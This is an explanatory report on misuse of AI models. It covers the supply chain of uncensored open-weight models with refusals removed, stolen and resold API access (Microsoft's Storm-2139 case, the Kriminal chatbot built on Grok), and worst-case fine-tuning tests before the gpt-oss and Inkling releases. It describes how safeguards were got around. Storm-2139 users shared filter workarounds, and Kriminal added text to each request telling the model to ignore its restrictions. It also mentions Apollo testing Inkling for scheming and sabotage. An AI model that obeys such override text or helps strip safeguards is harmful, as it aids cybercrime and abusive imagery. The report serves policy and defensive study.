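About 41% of the repositories held models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that a laptop or gaming computer can often run. Western companies developed the original models for 57% of the repositories, and Chinese companies developed those for 38%. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled at a little under half. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to a preference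 for Chinese models. If Western developers delayed their releases, people who remove refusals from models would still have plenty to work with.

In earlier research cited by 10a Labs, uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Even when a model complies, its answer may not be useful. For example, a small model may agree to write malware but produce code that doesn't work.

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that used these models. It began with 44,705 repositories and kept 1,643 that ran on an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. The rest included sexual role-play applications and coding tools. 10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

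### From producer to application

Several people typically handle an uncensored model. A producer takes a published model, removes its refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one such model. Automation made it easy to remove refusals, and the average number of original uncensored models produced each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards.

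A redistributor then compresses the model, usually by rounding its weights, and saves it in formats that suit ordinary computers. Three of the at least 1,011 redistributors produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of the three takes requests from the public on a page with about 3,000 discussions. Only 24% of producers also redistributed models. Redistributors download what producers have made public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinated.

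Some copies also reach a registry, an online library that works with a program for running models. A user types one command, and the program downloads and starts the model. Hugging Face is also a registry, but many application developers prefer one that makes installation this simple.

Finally, a developer builds an application around the model by giving it instructions, connecting it to other software and adding a chat window. 10a Labs describes two hacking tools that one developer built on the same existing uncensored model, without needing to alter it. Another 110 applications mentioned Telegram, where a developer can offer an uncensored model as a bot. People there can use the bot without installing anything or knowing where the model came from.

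Businesses use the same supply chain. One commercial AI service paid a well-known producer to make an uncensored model, and redistributors then published 73 copies of it. On GitHub, 77 repositories used either that model or the company's hosted service, and at least one imitated a chatbot marketed to criminals. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish who is accountable for harm when so many parties are involved, often in different countries.

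### Why deleting one repository does little

If Hugging Face deletes an original model, an average of 2.4 compressed copies remain on the site, but the number varies widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. Deleting that producer's account would remove less than 10% of the originals and copies combined, and leave the versions that are easiest to run.

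To make a model unavailable, moderators would have to find and delete every copy. If they had a 90% chance of deleting each copy, independently of the others, their chance of deleting all nine copies of a model would be 0.9^9, or about 39%. Even if they succeeded, anyone who had saved the model could upload it again under a less revealing name. Hugging Face also has no control over other registries or people's own computers.

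The second-largest redistributor, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. According to 10a Labs, copies of these models still circulate, although it doesn't give a number.

10a Labs considers redistributors the narrowest point in the supply chain because a few accounts handle so much of the redistribution. Removing these accounts would probably slow the supply of new models in convenient formats, and some casual users might not look further. But compression is partly automated, so others could take over. Removal would also affect people with no interest in uncensored models. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were among the copies that 10a Labs counted.

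### Easy installation and the growth of applications

Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth came before the surge in uncensored models. Applications began to increase faster in mid-2025, as the registry with one-command installation matured, but the output of original models didn't jump until November.

The applications' instructions also suggest that convenience mattered. About 43% mentioned that registry, while 14% told users to download a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powered 499 applications, or 30% of the total, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family being available in the registry by default. The producer whose originals had 1,800 copies supplied the models for only 109 applications, but these were more popular. They had 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars (a kind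 of public bookmark) that GitHub users had given to all the applications.

This makes ease of installation a better predictor of new applications than the number of uploads, but it doesn't prove that the registry caused the growth. Better coding assistants could have helped people write software in general faster during 2025, and better small models could have made the applications more useful. A stronger test would compare applications built on uncensored models with those built on ordinary open-weight models from the same registry. If both grew in number at the same rate, the cause probably had little to do with uncensored models.

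The finding still matters for hosts that want to limit misuse. Refusing to list an uncensored model in a registry, or at least not offering it by default, may discourage more developers than deleting obscure repositories would.

### What the counts can't settle

GPT-5 classified each Hugging Face repository once, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements. 10a Labs therefore doesn't know how many of the models it counted were uncensored, or how many uncensored models GPT-5 rejected. A keyword search also misses models with neutral names. Because 10a Labs went through 15 producers' accounts in full, its data may exaggerate well-known producers' share of the output.

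*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, used a different method and identified more than 11,000 uncensored models. Its software started from a small set of known examples and traced relationships between models, such as which ones people had compressed or merged. 10a Labs is therefore unlikely to have greatly exaggerated the scale, although the studies covered different periods and may have treated copies differently.

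The number of repositories also doesn't measure how many people publish or use their contents. One person can publish hundreds of models, and one model can have thousands of users or none. The applications had an average of about seven stars each, so many probably had few users beyond their developers. On the other hand, 10a Labs could search only public repositories. Criminals have good reasons not to publish their software on GitHub, and the count excludes any software they keep private.

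The 25% figure depends heavily on the definition of malice. 10a Labs counted applications as malicious if they were designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, or if they produced content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Some hacking tools have lawful uses, because companies pay professionals to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

The other 1,232 applications, or 75%, were ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for either legitimate or harmful purposes. If a tenth of these were malicious, the number of malicious applications would rise from 411 to 534, or about 33% of all applications. If a tenth of the 411 were legitimate, the malicious share would fall to about 23%. The study shows that people can easily build applications on uncensored models, but it can't show how most of those applications are used.

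### Reasons for wanting fewer refusals

Security work is the clearest legitimate reason to use models with their safeguards removed. In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this didn't work. Investigators need to show a model large amounts of material from the real attack, which can look like a request for help with an attack. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls this a "safety penalty" and says that safeguards increasingly block legitimate defensive tasks.

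Boudier recommends that companies set up an open-weight model on their own computers before they need it. This is a strong argument for making open-weight models available, but it does not show that every user needs one that never refuses. A company could fine-tune a model for its security team and keep the result private.

Other users object to refusals in principle. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the developer of one tool for removing refusals regards safety training as "censorship" and says that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The same developer claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Nobody has good evidence for or against this claim, since few people explain why they download a model.

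Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. But Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits don't justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi, who has studied how models refuse requests, would prefer people to be able to customise models without removing almost every safeguard. This would be hard to enforce on downloaded weights unless developers find a way to make safeguards more resistant to tampering.

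### A subscription on a crime forum

On 24 August 2026 the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for a subscription chatbot that would answer requests without ethical restrictions. Sophos warns in *Devil's advocate?* that such services reduce the technical skill needed for cybercrime. The seller, who had joined the forum in April, offered three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, and private models for individual customers. The service's website listed different plans at $22 to about $47, and Sophos couldn't explain the discrepancy.

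The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos couldn't verify this or any other claims about performance and privacy. Sophos judged "with low confidence" that the chatbot was based on Qwen. In security research, that phrase means the evidence is thin and the conclusion could easily be wrong.

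Sophos tested the chatbot's cheapest plan by asking for a simple program to control another person's computer remotely. The chatbot wrote the code and explained it in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test didn't show whether it worked.

If the service does run on an uncensored open-weight model, it may outlast services that rely on tricking ChatGPT or Claude, because those services stop working once OpenAI or Anthropic blocks the trick.

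Sellers' descriptions of their products are unreliable, though. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) described another chatbot for criminals, advertised as having "no filters". Researchers at ThreatDown examined its code and found that it relied on rented access to Grok, a hosted model. According to Red Sky Alliance, the security company Trellix couldn't tell whether a third service ran its own modified model or passed requests to someone else's. Rapid7, another security company, considers many such services short-lived, deceptive or rebranded.

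There is firmer evidence that some attackers choose uncensored models. Cisco Talos watched one attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. The security company ReliaQuest reviewed criminal forums and found some users moving to uncensored open-weight models, while others manipulated mainstream ones. Few users were trying to build their own AI hacking platforms.

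Uncensored models add more risk when the safeguards on other models work well. In the cases that Cisco Talos studied, attackers could usually get a model to comply by telling it that they had permission. An uncensored model saves such people little effort, but it matters more to someone whom a well-defended service would refuse or ban.

### Hugging Face's policy and how it applies it

Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces these rules in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, along with the warning that clear violations are "subject to immediate action". The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 2026. Hugging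 Face can remove content, suspend or close accounts, and act case by case on material that the listed bans don't cover.

Hugging Face's policy doesn't clearly prohibit uncensored models in general. Someone can remove a model's refusals without designing it to break into computers, even if the modified model will help with that when asked. The company therefore has to judge an uploader's purpose, often from little more than the model's name and description.

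Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the site took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other "unrestricted" models stayed online, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to the uploader, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that version.

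Differences in wording might explain why Hugging Face removed one of these models and kept the others, but not why it kept another uploader's GLM-5.3 model, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and software that records what people type. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one openly offensive model and left others up.

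Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site that were explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy clearly forbids. This could be due to limited staff, slow reporting or reluctance to moderate, but Hugging Face hasn't said which.

Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. He is more concerned about offering already modified models to everyone, and calls a collection of them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Stricter enforcement would mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. It would also inconvenience security researchers, unless Hugging Face verified their identities and gave them separate access.

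GitHub faces a similar difficulty with the applications. It bans projects that directly support unlawful attacks already causing technical harm, but it allows code that also has a legitimate use. Many of the cybersecurity tools in 10a Labs' data could qualify for that exception.

Hugging Face has acted on clearer violations. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all of the site's nearly 3.3 million public models and found five that carried malicious content. The largest campaign involved two supposedly uncensored models with a hidden Windows program that could give an attacker control of a computer. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled the files, but a copy of one was still available from another registry, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

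## Stolen and resold access to hosted models

People can get unapproved access to a hosted model without obtaining its weights. Some steal a customer's API key and send requests that look like the customer's. Others open accounts under false names, or buy ordinary access and resell it to strangers. The provider can cut them off only after it detects the misuse.

### Suppliers, resellers and buyers

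Thieves usually take keys from customers rather than from the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that often starts with businesses accidentally leaving keys in their apps, websites or public code. Some criminal groups specialize in collecting keys and login sessions, which they sell through brokers to resellers. A reseller runs a relay, a service that passes buyers' requests to the model through the reseller's accounts and replaces any that stop working.

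Malware is another source of stolen logins. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of still-active login sessions for technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft.

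Resellers can also get access without stolen accounts. One service, Poison Claude, offered cheap access to Anthropic's models by collecting the free $100 credits that Amazon gives new cloud customers. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Kirk found some sellers offering 70% to 90% off normal subscription prices, and Sophos saw forum users advertise brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

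Many buyers aren't criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial relays used in 187 academic papers. People use them because official access is expensive, requires a payment method they don't have, or isn't sold in their country. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study was written.

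Buyers also can't be sure which model they are getting. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the relays with a method that tries to identify a model from its answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API but only about 37% through the relays.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., November 2026) compared 20 relays with the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Neither study could establish where the relays got their access. But if many of them substitute weaker models, the number of people buying "Claude" or "GPT" from relays overstates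 how many actually get those models.

Some buyers unknowingly become a source of stolen logins. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In the best-documented case, Microsoft's security staff noticed in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including DALL-E, to businesses. Customers needed Microsoft's approval to use the service, but the stolen key let outsiders bypass that process.

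Microsoft cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on what Microsoft called "an anonymous message board known for spreading hateful material". It didn't name the board. On 19 December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and it later called the group Storm-2139.

Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (27 February 2025) alleges that the group took keys from several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know how the group had obtained every key, but its lawyer Masada had written in January, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, that the members collected credentials exposed on public websites. According to the complaint, the group then built an image-making program that people without programming skills could use, and a relay that sent their requests to Microsoft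 using the stolen keys.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices, with instructions for making prohibited images. Microsoft says the network made thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, and others were misogynistic, violent or hateful.

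Microsoft's filters still applied to requests sent with stolen keys, so users had to find ways around them and shared the ones that worked. Microsoft then blocked those methods for everyone.

The amended complaint names four people as toolmakers or suppliers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the UK, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. These are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft identified two other suppliers but kept one, in Austria, under an alias and dropped its claims against the other, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It also sued seven unnamed users. According to Microsoft, four of them made abusive images, while the other three used the stolen access apparently without breaking its content rules.

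### What the seizure achieved

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company called "instrumental to the criminal operation". The site was probably part of the group's relay network, since Microsoft asks the court in its amended complaint to keep one of that network's web addresses out of the defendants' control. Masada hoped the seizure would provide evidence about the group's members and finances. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers with accusations, including an unconfirmed claim that one relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft says the infighting helped it identify defendants.

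It's less clear how much abuse the seizure prevented. Microsoft says that cancelling and replacing the stolen keys stopped the group from using them after September 2024, three months before the lawsuit. It says the seizure disrupted the group's operations, but it hasn't published figures for activity before and after. It warned the court that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys, and that Yuen had already adapted the relay for Google's cloud service.

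Anyone who had saved the group's program still had it after the seizure, much as people kept LLaMA after Meta's takedown requests. But the program couldn't make images without a working key.

A lawsuit can also make this kind of theft expensive. Under one copyright claim, Microsoft said it was entitled to $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. Collecting that from people in four countries would be difficult. In May 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was referring suspects to the police, but it reported no arrests or judgment.

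### A criminal chatbot that rented Grok

In August 2026, ThreatDown traced a criminal chatbot called Kriminal to Grok. Its operators seem to have paid for their access, so no Grok customer had a stolen key to report. They charged from $12.99 to $99 a month and told forum users that the chatbot was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* connects Kriminal to Grok mainly on the basis of code that Kriminal's website sent to every visitor's browser. The code listed Kriminal's suppliers, with links to the pages where its operators could buy more credit. It described xAI, Grok's developer, as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs". It also listed models from Mistral and Meta, which Kriminal reached through another company, and Claude for long documents, but did not show where the Claude access came from.

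ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was, and it answered Grok 4. The website's code listed versions of Grok 3, so the two sources agree on the developer but not the version. ThreatDown treats the chatbot's answer as weak evidence, since an operator can instruct a chatbot to give any name. The code is stronger evidence because the operators had no reason to list a supplier that contradicted their sales pitch, but it doesn't show how many requests xAI answered. ThreatDown's report includes no response from xAI.

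ThreatDown argues that such services are hard to stop because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company, for example, sees a transfer but not what the customer bought. This is less true of xAI, which would have received the text of the requests. According to ThreatDown, Kriminal added the same block of text to every request, telling the model to ignore its restrictions. A host that searched for this text could have found and closed the account. Kriminal's operators could then have opened another account or switched to another model, but they would have had to keep doing so.

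Kriminal's website listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures were true, users had sent an average of about eight messages each, which is few for a service that ThreatDown calls one of the most popular of its kind.

### Bills and bans

When resellers use a stolen key, the customer it was stolen from usually gets the bill. Kirk describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April 2026, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Earlier research reported by MSSP Alert estimated that an attack could cost a victim as much as $100,000 a day. These figures come from striking cases and a worst-case estimate, and nobody has published a reliable total or average.

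Stolen access can also run up costs quickly. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes an attack that the security company CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through one company's account in two minutes before a rate limit slowed the traffic. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

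Providers respond by closing accounts. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The company doesn't say how many of these bans were for resale or theft. The eightfold rise between the last two periods could reflect more fake accounts, better detection, stricter rules or more users.

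Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. People who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal each one, so the error rate across all bans may be much lower.

Anthropic's threat report shows why the number of bans is a poor measure of success. The company accuses Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its Qwen models on them. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It says Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and Zhipu used 273 in ten days. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check its logs.

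If Anthropic is right, resold access can have effects that a ban can't reverse. A company that trains an open-weight model on a closed model's answers can pass some of the closed model's abilities to anyone who downloads the new model. Anthropic warns that the safeguards don't transfer with those abilities. Anthropic now tries to trace fake accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately, and it can ask users to prove their identity when it suspects resale.

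### How long the access lasted

None of the published cases gives the full time between a theft and its discovery, but several show how long someone used the access.

| Case | What is known about its length | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Began before July 2024; stolen keys still in use on 17 September | Microsoft noticed prohibited images in late July |
| Data thieves using a victim's Claude key, 2026 | About three weeks | Not disclosed |
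| Political hacker using stolen Claude keys, 2026 | A month | Not disclosed |
| Software architect's account, April 2026 | Unknown | The bill |
| Kriminal, 2026 | Web address in use at least three months before exposure | ThreatDown read the website's code |

In Microsoft's case, the group was still using other stolen keys about seven weeks after the company found the first one. The political hacker made requests harder to spot by mixing them with those of the keys' real owners, and had gained internal access to at least 14 organisations. Three or four weeks is enough time to do serious damage. These cases may be unrepresentative, because thieves who use a key sparingly are less likely to be reported.

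A provider that discovers a theft late can also lose evidence. Microsoft told the court that it stores requests and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If it notices a stolen key only after two months, it may have no record of what the thief generated during the first month.

The LLaMA leak was easy to notice but impossible to undo. By contrast, a provider can cancel a stolen key so that it stops working for everyone who bought access through it, but the theft can go unnoticed for weeks. Customers can shorten that delay by capping their spending and restricting where a key works, as Kirk recommends.

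Theft also weakens staged release, and bans only partly repair the damage. A provider that limits a new model to approved customers relies on each customer to protect its keys. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI company's testing system, took its keys, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. However, members of a Discord group did get into Claude Mythos Preview during its limited release.

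## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing for the worst case before releasing weights

The host of a model can cancel a stolen key or strengthen a weak filter. A developer that publishes weights cannot halt the release later, so it needs to find out beforehand what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss in August 2025. Thinking Machines, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did so for Inkling in July 2026.

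Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only the published version, which attackers can fine-tune. Refusal rates may also reveal less about larger models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the guide jointly.

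Few developers test open-weight models in a way that reflects these risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards it proposes, and most met none.

### OpenAI's simulated attacker

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes and ran its worst-case tests on the larger, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights. The company stored most of these at about half a byte each, so the model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

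Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They assumed that this attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, since someone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers then acted as attackers, using the company's own training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, until it complied with nearly all unsafe requests while still doing well on general tests. Next, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't release either version.

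OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to what the company calls "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models, so Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

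### What the tests found

The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Experts, about 20% | Higher | Behind |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Average, 40% | Higher | Behind |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Median expert, 42% | Lower | Behind |
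| Laboratory know-how that is rarely written down | Strong expert, 63%; expert consensus, 80% | Between the two | Within about a point |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Strong expert, 36.4% | Lower | Behind |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | No clear gain from fine-tuning | About 3 points behind |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | 0% | Equal, at 0% |

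(A "strong expert" scored higher than about 80% of the experts tested.)

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing to answer, but the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It failed them mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and extra training in hacking didn't fix these general weaknesses.

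Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when searching published code for flaws, but would risk being noticed when attacking a live system.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025.

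Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so the tests were demanding in that respect. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and that other researchers had got better results from models by giving them more elaborate software. The software that people can connect to gpt-oss will improve even though its weights won't change, so a test from 2025 can't establish the most that someone could do with the model in 2027.

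A test that finds no danger is also weaker evidence than one that does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its methods: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. As a result, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and tried stronger software around the model. Although the reviewers could improve the evidence, OpenAI alone decided whether it was good enough. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the lack of external oversight.

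### Thinking Machines' account of Inkling

Thinking Machines launched Inkling on 15 July 2026. It has about a trillion weights and can process text, images and audio, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Inkling's full weights were available at launch, but that the company was withholding the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The company released Inkling-Small's weights by the end of the month.

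OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 first, whereas Thinking Machines started with its larger model. It still made sense to test the smaller model, Inkling-Small, separately, because it has 276 billion weights and more people can afford to run it.

Thinking Machines explained its decision on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Its own staff had tested what both models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. They had also tried general harmful requests, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models in all these areas.

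Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research tested whether it would scheme, commit sabotage or recognise that it was being tested.

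Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities, citing OpenAI's work as its framework. It concluded from all this evidence that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk of gpt-oss by test scores alone and listed this as a limitation. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. This is useful because a model that scores no higher than its rivals can still increase misuse if it is much more convenient. Ease of installation, for example, seems to have increased misuse of applications built on uncensored models.

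For future models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. Selected defenders would first use a hosted model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some could also fine-tune it, and approved safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would then get monitored access, which should reveal patterns of misuse before anyone could download the weights.

Thinking Machines already offers hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service. Customers can adapt a model with their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. This allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off.

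The company says these steps won't automatically end in an open release. It plans to publish what evidence would justify moving to the next step and what would make it stop, but it hasn't yet. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether an early stage is a real test or only a delay. Inkling doesn't show how the steps work in practice, because its weights were public from the first day.

### Marginal risk

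Both companies relied partly on marginal risk, an idea that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. If an open-weight model only repeats facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia, it adds little risk, even if the facts are dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps for assessing a kind of misuse: describing the threat and who would carry it out, assessing the risk that exists without open models, describing the defences against that risk, looking for evidence that open models add to it, considering how easily defenders could adapt, and stating assumptions and uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had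 increased the danger, though this didn't make them wrong.

The method can also support a case against open release. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence that image generators fine-tuned to depict particular people added risk, because they made sexual fakes much easier to produce than Photoshop had.

In contrast, they judged in 2024 that open models added little to the risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't shift the balance towards attackers. Two years later, as Thinking Machines notes, Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date quickly, but weights released partly because of it stay public.

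### How a moving baseline can hide growing risk

The answer also depends on what a developer compares its model with. If the developer always compares it with the best model already available, the standard changes each time someone releases a better one.

Suppose a developer measures risk in points and approves any release that adds no more than 3 points over the previous release. Five releases in a row that each add 2 points would all be approved, even though together they add 10.

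| Release | Points added to the previous total | Total if every release goes ahead | Within the limit, compared with the previous release? | Within the limit, compared with the starting point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Third | 2 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Fifth | 2 | 10 | Yes | No |

All five releases pass when the developer compares each with the one before, even though together they add 10 points, more than three times the limit. The developer would have stopped at the second release if it had compared each one with a fixed starting point.

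Bengio and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" scenario, and argue that developers or regulators must agree on a stable limit for tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a developer judging an open release by comparing it with the last one as a "slippery slope". Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning in the gpt-oss study.

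The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell while OpenAI was still testing it, because other developers released new open-weight models. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available at the time, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Then Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to its comparison and found them competitive with gpt-oss in biology, which supported its conclusion that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do.

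OpenAI's decision may still have been right. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's danger relative to rival models, because OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those models or given them the same tools. OpenAI had also checked gpt-oss against its own High threshold, which didn't depend on rivals' models.

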